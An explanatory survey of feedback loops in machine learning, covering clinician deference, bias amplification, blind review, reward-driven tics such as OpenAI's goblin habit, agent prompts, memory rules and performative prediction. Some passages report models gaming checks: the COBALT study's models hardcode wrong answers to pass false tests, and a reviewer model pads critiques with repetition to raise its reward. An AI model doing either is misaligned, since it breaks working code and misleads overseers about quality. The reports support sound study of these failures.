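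In the simulated scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, which provides comfort instead of a cure, and the patient dies. The hospital records a death, so the false alarm looks like a correct prediction. In the simulation, each false alarm changed the recorded outcome from survival to death with probability p, which plays the same role as a in the copying model but applies to only one kind of error. Most runs set p to 1, the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. The simulation therefore estimates the damage that deference could do, but does not measure how much doctors defer.

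The damage depended heavily on the rate of false alarms. The risk threshold with the best F1 score at launch caused false alarms for 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold, which caused them for 9%, scored slightly lower at first but left the model better at ranking patients by risk in later years. A given false alarm rate also does more harm when real cases are rare. If 1% of survivors trigger false alarms, 0.99% of all records become wrong when 99% of patients survive, but only 0.01% when 1% survive.

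Wrong labels did more damage to flexible models. When 20% of survivors triggered false alarms at the start, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted measurements, because the larger network could fit the wrong labels more closely. Without corrupted labels, the network eventually outperformed logistic regression. Two standard ways of restraining a network reduced the damage substantially: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

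Adam and colleagues also compared two ways of retraining the model from scratch. When they kept all past data, including the clean records from before deployment, frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones. When they used a sliding window that discarded older records, frequent updates did much more harm once the clean records had dropped out.

In one simulated comparison, a model with a 20% false-alarm rate, half of whose false alarms became wrong labels, degraded considerably less than a model with a 10% rate, all of whose false alarms became wrong labels, though both began with about the same number of wrong labels. Raising the threshold to lower the false-alarm rate removes only the errors just above the threshold, while the simulated corrections fell on errors at random, including those the model was most confident about. Having people catch half of a model's errors may therefore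 help more than using a model that makes half as many, provided the errors they catch are equally varied.

Techniques that search for wrong labels mostly failed. One retrains the model without a record to see whether its performance improves, and another, called Data Shapley, averages this comparison over many subsets of the data. A third removes the cases on which the model is least confident. On a dataset about income, all three beat chance at finding labels that the researchers had flipped at random, but they were worse at finding labels that the model's own errors had flipped. On a dataset about credit risk, none beat chance at finding those. A label that repeats the model's mistake is hard to detect because it matches what the model already predicts.

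The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to retrain without any of the new cases that the model had flagged. This removed all the corrupted labels, but also all the deaths that the model had correctly predicted. The second most effective remedy gave more weight to training cases that improved results on a small set of trusted labels, but it slowed learning when no labels were corrupted.

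A third method, borrowed from research on dishonest or confused survey answers, adjusts the model's predicted probabilities for a known rate of false labels. It helped less than the other two on the hospital data, but Adam and colleagues recommend it because it requires few resources and is easy to add. Its benefit was smaller on the income data.

Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, where doctors do not see its predictions. Such a trial cannot reveal error amplification, because the predictions cannot affect what doctors do. After deployment, a model that is getting worse may appear to hold steady or improve when the hospital compares its predictions with the corrupted records.

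### Repeated exposure to a biased system

The copying model keeps h constant, as if people's independent judgement stayed the same however long they worked with the system. The rest of the faces experiment suggests that their judgement can change.

Glickman and Sharot showed participants sets of faces, exactly half of which were more sad than happy. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets. They traced the increase to noise in the participants' answers by training the same network on other labels with the same 3-point bias toward "more sad".

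| Training labels | Correct labels | Lean towards "more sad" in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When the faces are poor predictors of the label, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common label. A network trained on random labels answered "more sad" every time. Careless reviewing can therefore turn a small shared bias into a large one.

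Another 50 people then worked with the network trained on participants' answers. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing any of its answers, 56.3% on average over the next 300 trials, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. These figures count only the first answer on each trial, which participants gave before they saw the network's answer for those faces. They could not have been copying that answer, so they must have learned the network's bias toward "more sad" from earlier trials. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such increase.

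The result also appeared in a task where participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their estimates averaged 0.6 percentage points too high beforehand and 2.7 points too high during 30 trials alongside an algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points on average. In a longer follow-up, the bias averaged about 5 points and grew over time. Participants thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about the same.

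The tasks were short and involved quick judgements, and the researchers did not test how long the effect lasts. They also never retrained the network on the last group's answers, so they did not complete a second turn of the loop. If the same effect occurred in a company's reviewers, h would rise with exposure. In the copying model, every extra point of h adds a point to the system's final error rate, even if nobody copies.

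### When assistance makes labels more accurate

People also learn from a good system. In the dots task, an algorithm that was always right reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a longer follow-up, the improvement averaged 3.6 points and grew with practice. Again, participants gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer, so their own judgement had improved.

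Copying improves the labels whenever the system is more accurate than an unaided reviewer, that is, when m is below h. In the copying model, this benefit cannot last if g is positive, because the system's error rate always settles above h. But g can be negative. If reviewers' mistakes are partly random, training can average them out. This happened with the faces, where the participants' labels were 63% correct and the network trained on them was 66% correct. With h = 5% and g = −1%, the error rate settles at 4% without copying and at 3% if reviewers copy half the time. Average accuracy is still an incomplete guide. The faces network made fewer mistakes than the participants, but its lean towards "more sad" was five times as large as theirs.

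Reviewers can also be selective about what they copy. Judged by the panel's grades, the classifier was about as accurate as the students on the 27 clear X-rays. Even so, after seeing its answer, the students corrected 61 wrong verdicts and changed only 40 right ones to wrong. Together with the students' final answers, these counts imply that students who disagreed with the classifier switched to its answer about 28% of the time when it was right and 17% of the time when it was wrong. The copying model uses the same a for both cases, so it would overstate the harm here.

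Assistance also helps with things people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which people and a language model labelled what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker. In several cases, the model found a clue that the annotators had missed. One was in an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian.

### Asking for a verdict before showing the answer

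The annotators on that project gave their own judgement before they saw the model's. This procedure, called blind first review, gives reviewers a second opinion but first records what they thought without it. The X-ray study used it too. Students recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw the classifier's answer and gave a final diagnosis. Measured against the repository's labels, their first diagnoses were 60.4% accurate, the same as in the session without the classifier.

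In the copying model, blind verdicts would expose the hidden errors. Once the system's true error rate reaches 15%, reviewers who can see its answers disagree with about 8 in every 200. If the company hid the answers, they would disagree with about 40. Dividing 8 by 40 would also show the company that reviewers who can see the answers judge independently 20% of the time and copy the other 80%.

Of those 40 disagreements, 30 would be the system's errors and 10 the reviewers' own, and someone has to decide which is which. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert decided the labels for a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreement. An expert who looks only at disagreements never sees cases where the person and the system made the same mistake.

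The main drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole task before getting any help, and so loses whatever time the suggestions would have saved. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, suggestions saved no time. Workers spent 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which suggestions reduced annotation time and cost.

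Adam and colleagues propose recording a doctor's opinion just before and just after the model's prediction appears. This extra step could disrupt hospital care, and they consider it feasible only for a randomly chosen fraction of patients. Comparing the two opinions would show how much the model sways doctors and which of its predictions are unreliable. The hospital could then leave the cases with unreliable predictions out of retraining.

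Blind review is easiest when the answer is a category or a number. It is harder with a chatbot's written replies. A customer can complain about a reply only after reading it, and a paid checker who wrote a full reply before seeing the chatbot's would need far longer for each case. It would be faster for the checker to look up just the key fact, such as the late fee, before opening the chatbot's reply.

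Hiding the system's current answer also doesn't remove the influence of the answers a reviewer has already seen. The participants who drifted towards "more sad" always gave their first verdicts before seeing the system's answer. A company could collect some verdicts from people who rarely see the system's output, and a widening gap between their verdicts and those of the regular reviewers would be a sign of drift.

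## How a report changes later outputs

A customer asks the billing chatbot why her bill went up, and it tells her to phone the helpline. She presses the thumbs-down button and writes, "Stop sending me to the helpline. Just explain the bill." Her complaint does not affect the chatbot's later answers until the company uses it to update the system. The company can turn it into a corrected label, a reward, a written rule or a filter on the training data, and each of these has effects that she did not ask for.

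### Four ways to act on a complaint

Someone at the company makes a corrected label by writing the answer the chatbot should have given, in this case an explanation of the bill, and adding it to the training data with the customer's question. The next round of training makes the chatbot more likely to reproduce that answer, including its length, tone and any mistakes. Customers notice a difference only when the company releases the retrained model. Kongsilp's simulated shopping assistant learned every night, but a company may retrain its chatbot only every few months. A single new example among thousands also tends to have little effect.

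The company can instead turn the thumbs-down into a reward. This is usually slower, because the company has to train a reward model on many such ratings before it can train the chatbot. It also loses the information that the customer's remark was about the helpline. Her rating records only that she disliked the answer, and from the rating alone, the cause could have been the answer's tone or the size of the bill.

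A written rule is much faster. An engineer can add "Do not refer customers to the helpline" to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. The weights stay the same, the rule applies from the next conversation, and the engineer can delete it just as quickly. But the rule also applies to a customer who reports a stolen card and should phone at once. Similarly, Anthropic's instruction to make Claude Code less wordy also lowered the quality of its code. A company can narrow a rule by storing it in a memory that the system searches for similar questions, as Intel did with its users' corrections, but the rule then has no effect when the search fails to find it.

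The company can filter its training data by deleting old answers that mention the helpline, so the next model does not learn from them. The model already in use does not change. The deleted answers may include the only examples of what to do about a stolen card, and filtering does not add any examples of a good explanation.

### Why a reward affects the whole answer

A reward also affects parts of the answer that the reviewer did not care about, and the formula for the reinforcement-learning update shows why. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let R(y) be the reward for that answer. The goal of training is to maximise the expected reward, J, the sum of π(y|x) × R(y) over all possible answers. The gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest.

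Only π depends on the weights, so ∇J is the sum of R(y) × ∇π(y|x). Calculus gives ∇π = π × ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over the answers that the model gives:

**∇J = average of R(y) × ∇log π(y|x)**

The algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient from a sample of answers. It usually replaces R with the advantage, A, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward. This makes the estimate less noisy without changing its direction on average.

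A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

**update from one answer = A × (∇log π(token 1) + ∇log π(token 2) + ...)**

The same A multiplies every term. If the answer scored above average, the update raises the probability of every token in it, whether or not that token contributed to the score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of this method that divides A by the spread of the rewards and limits the size of each step, but still gives every token in an answer the same A.

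Suppose the company samples four answers to the customer's question and rewards the two that do not mention the helpline.

| Answer | Mentions the helpline | Greets the customer by name | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 0 | −0.5 |

In a very simple model, one adjustable number for each feature controls how often that feature appears. The update moves each number in proportion to the covariance between the feature and the reward, which is the sum of the advantages of the answers that have the feature, divided by four. This covariance is −0.25 for the helpline and +0.125 for the greeting. The chatbot will mention the helpline less often, as the customer wanted, but it will also greet more people by name.

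If greetings are unrelated to the reward, accidents like this cancel out over many questions. But if raters slightly prefer answers with a greeting, or if the model's good explanations usually happen to begin with one, more training makes the greeting more common.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT used to let people choose from several personalities, including "Nerdy". OpenAI used a system prompt to make Nerdy an enthusiastic, playful mentor, and also trained its models with a reward that encouraged this style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

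After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users first complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to examine its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

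With GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed a bigger increase, and OpenAI looked for its source. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's playful system prompt explained part of this. To check whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words.

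That percentage is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how large the advantage was. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the extra reward may have been for the playfulness. Either way, answers with creature words tended to score higher, so the update would have made those words more common.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The model uses the same weights with or without the prompt, so a habit learned under one prompt can appear under another. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training.

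Training a model on its own outputs could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes a tic more frequent, some of the answers containing it become examples for supervised learning, and training on them makes it more frequent still. The tic can then persist without the reward, because supervised training treats each example as correct. When OpenAI searched the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

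OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

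The quickest remedy for a model that had already learned to talk about goblins was a written rule. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction in Codex, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the rule.

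Most uses of "frog" in the data were legitimate, so a filter that deleted every example that mentioned an animal would have removed useful ones.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, which did not report training a model with the reward but without the reused answers, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reuse added. The evidence about the reward is stronger because it comes from comparing answers to the same tasks. The case also shows that corrections can arrive late when one model's outputs help train the next.

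### Failed attempts in the prompt

A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and text that describes an error can make the error more likely. The clearest evidence comes from agents, language models that act by calling tools such as a calendar or a file system. When a call fails, the software around the model usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt and asks the model to continue.

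In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether this record makes a model less likely to repeat the call. He used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each test had a fixed faulty call, such as one with a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. The record made all six models more likely to repeat the call. Given a choice between the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones, the models' average probability of making the failed call rose from 6% to 54%. Three of the models also repeated faulty Python code, even though the error messages came from a real Python interpreter.

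Gumaan separated the effect of the repeated text from that of the error message by replacing the message with an acknowledgement that mentioned neither success nor failure. This produced 83% of the original effect in the office tests, so most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the prompt. The error message made a repeat slightly more likely in the office tests and slightly less likely in the Python tests. A more detailed error message made no measurable difference, but one that quoted the failed call a second time made a repeat more likely.

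An instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of a repeat. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the call's effect on that probability. A note saying only that the first attempt had failed worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from leaving out the text of the failed call.

Gumaan then let one model, with half a billion weights, work freely on 24 tasks.

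| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt includes the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
| The software deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| The prompt includes the call, but the software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

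Deleting the failed attempt caused the most repetition. The model then received the same prompt again, and because it always wrote the most probable next token, it made the same call. Blocking exact repeats stopped most of them, but the model solved no more tasks than before. In one run, the model kept making the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it.

The instruction improved the success rate by four tasks out of 24, even though its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Gumaan does not claim to know why.

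These errors came from programs, but a customer's complaint can put wrong text into a prompt in the same way. If a chatbot quotes a $15 late fee when the correct figure is $12, the rule "Never say that the late fee is $15" puts the wrong figure in every conversation. For very small models, "The late fee is $12" is probably safer because it leaves the wrong figure out. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion weights, so the result provides little evidence about whether the list of creatures in the Codex rule was a problem for GPT-5.5.

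### Corrections stored as rules

Larger models can use a memory to learn from past failures. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent on 97 banking requests from simulated customers. It could search about 700 policy documents, and an attempt succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. The agent attempted each request four times, always in a new conversation. Its weights never changed, but after each conversation it could store a rule of the form "when this situation arises, do that".

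The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not the right action. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table shows average success over the four attempts.

| Model | No memory | Memory, success or failure only | Memory, with corrections |
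|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

Results were about the same in all conditions on the first attempt and differed after that. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 26 requests on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth. Mistral Large had never completed 84 of the requests without memory. It completed 22 of these with corrections, compared with 5 when it was told only whether it had succeeded. Telling a model the right action was therefore much more useful than warning it about the wrong one.

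This seems to contradict Gumaan's result, but here the memory held general rules instead of copies of failed calls, the agent used them in later conversations, and the models were far larger. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

An agent can also apply stored rules in situations they don't fit. When Mistral Large had completed a request after learning from corrections, it completed the same request on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from success or failure alone. Tablan and colleagues note that a rule general enough to help another model is also general enough to be applied wrongly in a situation that only looks similar. Corrections did not clearly harm the agent's performance on requests it could already handle. Mistral Large had completed 13 requests without memory, and it completed 10 of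 them at least once with corrections, a drop that could be due to chance.

The rules did help other models. Mistral Large did better with the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, reaching 28.9%, than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's memory. A single correction in a shared memory can thus affect several systems at once, even if the correction is mistaken.

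The experiment did not test mistaken corrections, because all the feedback came from the benchmark's answer key. The agent's instructions forbade it to weaken or contradict a "verified rule", with a narrow exception for merging similar cases. With real customers, an incorrect rule could receive the same protection. Tablan and colleagues say that other parts of their memory system deal with unreliable feedback, but they did not evaluate those parts here. They ran each condition once, on requests that the agent received repeatedly. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the system.

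### Acting on wrong reports

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how acting on bad feedback can change a model's answers. They started with 1,080 answers to instructions with requirements a program could check, such as a length limit. The answers met 84% of the requirements. A second language model then looked for faults without access to the instructions, and the first model revised its answers in response.

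After one revision using the judge's reports, the answers met only 70% of the requirements. They met 87% when the researchers told the model to revise without a report, and 90% when the model was given a perfect list of the unmet requirements. With the judge's reports, the model fixed about as many requirements as it did without a report (90 versus 98) but broke about six times as many (331 versus 56). In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had marked something correct as wrong. In the other 146, the model broke a requirement while trying to fix something else.

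On a smaller set of answers, three rounds of such feedback lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. Feedback from a more realistic judge, which was given the user's request but not the detailed requirements, still lowered the share by 8 points in one round.

A simple model shows how precise reports need to be. Let q be their precision, the share that identify a real error. Acting on a correct report fixes the error with probability r, and acting on a false one spoils something that was right with probability b. Each revision also causes c new errors elsewhere on average. The average number of errors removed per report is:

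**net gain = q × r − (1 − q) × b − c**

Reports do more good than harm only if q, the share of them that are correct, is greater than (b + c)/(r + b). With r = 80%, b = 40% and c = 0.08, this threshold is 40%.

Precision also depends on how good the system already is. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 20 in every 100 answers are wrong, the reviewer makes 16 correct reports and 8 false ones, so precision is 67%. If the system improves until only 5 in 100 are wrong, the same reviewer makes 4 correct reports and 9.5 false ones on average, and precision falls to 30%. With the numbers above, the reviewer's reports would now make the system worse instead of better.

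Kumar and colleagues also attribute the harm mainly to low precision, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing their first results. Their later tests were consistent with it, though each compared only a few kinds of feedback. On arithmetic problems, revision itself did most of the damage. Telling the model to revise was enough to cut the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while the share fell only to 85% with the judge that could not see the problems. When given the full information, a different judge model improved the results on all three sets of tasks the researchers tried.

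An incorrect test can also lead a model to make its program worse. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write programs and sometimes gave them false test results. In one example, a model wrote a correct program, then changed it to satisfy a wrong test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models made such changes, for example by writing the wrong answer directly into the code. Training on examples with false test results made models less likely to abandon a correct program but did not eliminate the problem.

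Reviewer models can also learn to produce too many complaints. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two answers, explain what was wrong with them and pick the better one. When existing models picked the right answer, their explanations were flawed about 20% to 30% of the time, and more often in some models. The researchers therefore added a reward for explanations that resembled those written by people.

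The researchers first measured recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that the model also made. The model learned to list too many criticisms, and its performance on benchmarks fell. If the reviewer makes 4 points, a model that lists 20 and includes all 4 has a recall of 100%, while one that lists 4 and matches 3 has a recall of 75%. On F1, which also accounts for precision, the long list scores 0.33 and the short one 0.75.

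With F1 as the explanation reward, the model's explanations and choices both improved at first. After longer training, the model began to repeat the same criticism, and its explanation reward rose while its choices got worse. The human critiques were still a useful training signal, but F1 also rewarded repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore instructed the model that calculated the similarity to check for repeated points first.

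### Errors that models miss on their own

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models fixed flawed answers more often when given the user's complaint. A company could try to screen out bad reports before acting on them, and the same researchers examined two decisions that such screening involves.

Some complaints apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, that is a personal preference, and training on it would change the recipe for everyone. A language model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as relevant to all users who might ask the same question. A person checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%. Many of the complaints that aren't relevant to everyone would be better stored in a memory for the user who made them than used to retrain a shared model.

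Automated judges were poor at deciding whether a revision was an improvement. The researchers took deliberately damaged answers that a large model had repaired only when given a complaint. They showed a judge model the revisions made with and without the complaint, but not the complaint itself, and asked which was better. It preferred the repaired answer in only 54.6% of cases, and otherwise chose the unrepaired one or called it a tie. The same judge model had earlier identified which answers were repaired, but it had been given a description of the error for that task.

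For complaints from real conversations, the judge preferred the repaired answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for a smaller one. These figures are less certain because the judge agreed only weakly with human annotation on those conversations. The experiment with planted errors also suggests why the judges fail. When the large model judged the smaller one's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have repaired the error with or without a complaint, but in only 72.2% of cases where it would have needed the complaint. A company that used the same model to decide which corrections to keep would be most likely to reject those about errors the model could not find by itself.

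## What happens over repeated rounds of learning

Each time a company makes its monthly update to its billing chatbot, it repeats the whole cycle. After enough rounds, the chatbot may reach a state that further updates barely change, or it may keep drifting. A stable state can still be a bad one, since each update can reproduce the previous month's mistakes.

### When retraining settles

Some predictions change what they predict, as when drivers avoid a forecast traffic jam. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles under such conditions. They write θ for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear once that model is in use. In ordinary supervised learning, D is the same for every model. Here, each model brings about its own data, and retraining fits the next model to them:

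**next θ = the weights with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ)**

The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they lead to are at most ε × d apart. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average amount the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves up around its lowest point, with the slope rising by at least γ per unit of distance. Smoothness, β, limits the change in slope to β for each unit that a data point moves.

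Now take two models that are d apart and retrain both. Their data are at most εd apart, so at any given point the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd. A loss is lowest where its slope is zero. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit, a difference of βεd in the slope can move the lowest point by at most βεd/γ. After one round:

**new distance ≤ (εβ/γ) × old distance**

If εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the two models closer together, wherever they started. Both approach the same weights, which further retraining would not change. Perdomo and colleagues call a model with these weights performatively stable.

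Suppose the billing chatbot also tells customers how long they would wait on the helpline. If it announced nothing, the average wait would be 20 minutes. For each minute it announces, some people decide not to call, which shortens the wait by ε minutes, so announcing θ minutes leads to a wait of 20 − εθ minutes. Every week, the company retrains the chatbot to announce the previous week's average wait. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, and the factor is ε.

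| Announced wait, in minutes | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| Week 1 | 15 | 5 |
| Week 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Week 3 | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| Week 4 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Stable value | 13.3 | 8 (never reached) |

The gap between the announced wait and the stable value halves each week when ε = 0.5 and grows by half each week when ε = 1.5. In the second case, a short announced wait attracts so many callers that the next figure is far too long, and the reverse happens a week later. The factor depends only on the size of the response, so the same rule applies to loops that swing back and forth and loops that drift in one direction. The copying model of the reviewers also follows this rule, with the copying rate a as its factor, so it settled for every a below 1.

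Perdomo and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For example, if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate between two values forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. But a particular system may converge even if it doesn't meet the condition. In a simulation with 18,357 credit records, applicants adjusted three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the adjustments were small and diverged when they were large. A version that took only one small training step per round also converged when the adjustments were small, although none of the values of ε in the experiment met the theoretical condition for that version.

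Retraining settles more easily when some of the data are not influenced by the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), the factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ if such data make up a share α of the total. Suppose half of the waits in the chatbot's training data come from a branch whose callers never hear the announcement and always wait 20 minutes. With ε = 1.5, the factor falls to 0.75 and the announced wait settles at 11.4 minutes. But callers who hear it wait 2.9 minutes and those at the branch still wait 20, so the stable value is wrong for both groups. If the independent data change, the stable value moves too. Lee and Zrnic find that retraining on recent data can follow slow changes but does badly when they are fast and unpredictable.

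### A stable model may not be the best one

Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that resulted from using the previous one. Retraining does not compare the data that would result from using different models, so it can settle on a model with larger errors than another would have. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to loans.

Suppose a bank's borrowers fall into a risky half and a safe half. Without the model's influence, 60% of the risky borrowers and 40% of the safe ones would default. The model predicts a default rate of 50% plus θ for the risky half and 50% minus θ for the safe half. The bank sets interest rates based on these predictions, which raises the risky half's true default rate by 0.3 × θ and lowers the safe half's by the same amount.

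| Model | Predicted defaults, risky half | Actual defaults, risky half | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before the model existed | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable under retraining | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Lowest error | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model predicts the right rate, but a model that exaggerates has a lower error. The exaggerated predictions cause more risky borrowers and fewer safe ones to default, which makes both groups' outcomes more certain and therefore easier to predict. The model becomes more accurate by changing what happens to borrowers, and this harms the risky half. A system can therefore have a low error on data it has influenced even when its influence was harmful.

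Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, the stable model and the lowest-error model are at most 2Lε/γ apart. Here L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves, ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. If the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable model is therefore nearly as good as the lowest-error one.

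These guarantees do not carry over directly to chatbots. They assume that the loss is convex in the model's weights, which is not true of neural networks. A neural network's loss can have many low points, and a small change in the data can send training to a different one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes a weaker assumption, that the loss is strongly convex in the model's predictions, as squared error is. Retraining then converges to a stable model or close to one, but the proof needs a stronger assumption about how smoothly the data respond to the model. A developer rarely knows how customers would respond to a chatbot that does not exist yet, so much of the evidence has to come from experiments.

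### Learning from the model's own labels

A common loop is simple enough to analyse without assuming convexity. Users post photographs online with labels from a model, and the developer later collects them as training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when the developer retrains on this growing collection. In each round, people label m new items and the latest model labels another k. The paper measures how far a bias in the model's labels, such as the share of photographs labelled "dog", moves from its level in the human labels.

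The growth of the bias depends on how much each round of training adds. Let δ be the largest difference between the bias in a model's outputs and the bias in its training data. Let p be the share of model-labelled items in the data, and suppose that the bias has stopped growing. If b is the bias in the data, then b = p(b + δ), because human labels contribute none and the model's labels carry b plus whatever training added. Solving for b and adding δ gives the bias of the model itself:

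**largest bias = δ/(1 − p)**

This equals Taori and Hashimoto's bound, (m + k)/m × δ. If training adds one percentage point of bias each round, the total can reach 2 points when half of the new labels come from the model and 5 points when 80% do. With no human labels, the formula sets no limit. Reviewers' copied errors build up in the same way, with a in place of p.

The bound assumes that the model never adds more than δ, whatever labels it learns from, and that more data do not make this worse. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method with this property consistently calibrated. Their example is a set of photographs of female health workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing to tell the two apart. A model that always gives the most probable label calls all of them nurses. A model that samples, randomly answering "nurse" two-thirds of the time, preserves the original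 proportions in the next round's data. But sampling labels only 56% of these photographs correctly, compared with 67% for the model that always answers "nurse".

In experiments, systems that behaved like samplers were more stable. Taori and Hashimoto first trained an image classifier on a collection of pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled "dog" had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Although the classifier always gave its most probable label, it could still behave like a sampler, because networks that fit their training data very closely can reproduce the proportions of labels in that data among cases they cannot tell apart. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively because the collection kept growing, so a developer who looked only at accuracy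 would have missed the growing bias.

The results of the second test were much less stable. A model labelled activities and people in photographs, and the researchers looked at activities, such as cooking, in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. Women made up 70% of the people in the human labels and 90% in the first model's answers, so δ was already about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the share of women in the model's answers was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities in which most people were men, the share of women fell below 10%. Because the two shares moved in opposite directions, an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

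With language models, the method of picking words made a large difference. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, complete sentences and then trained it on a mixture of its own and human completions. One condition drew words at random from the likely ones, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole completion. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random drawing and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The second increase exceeded the bound, probably because beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

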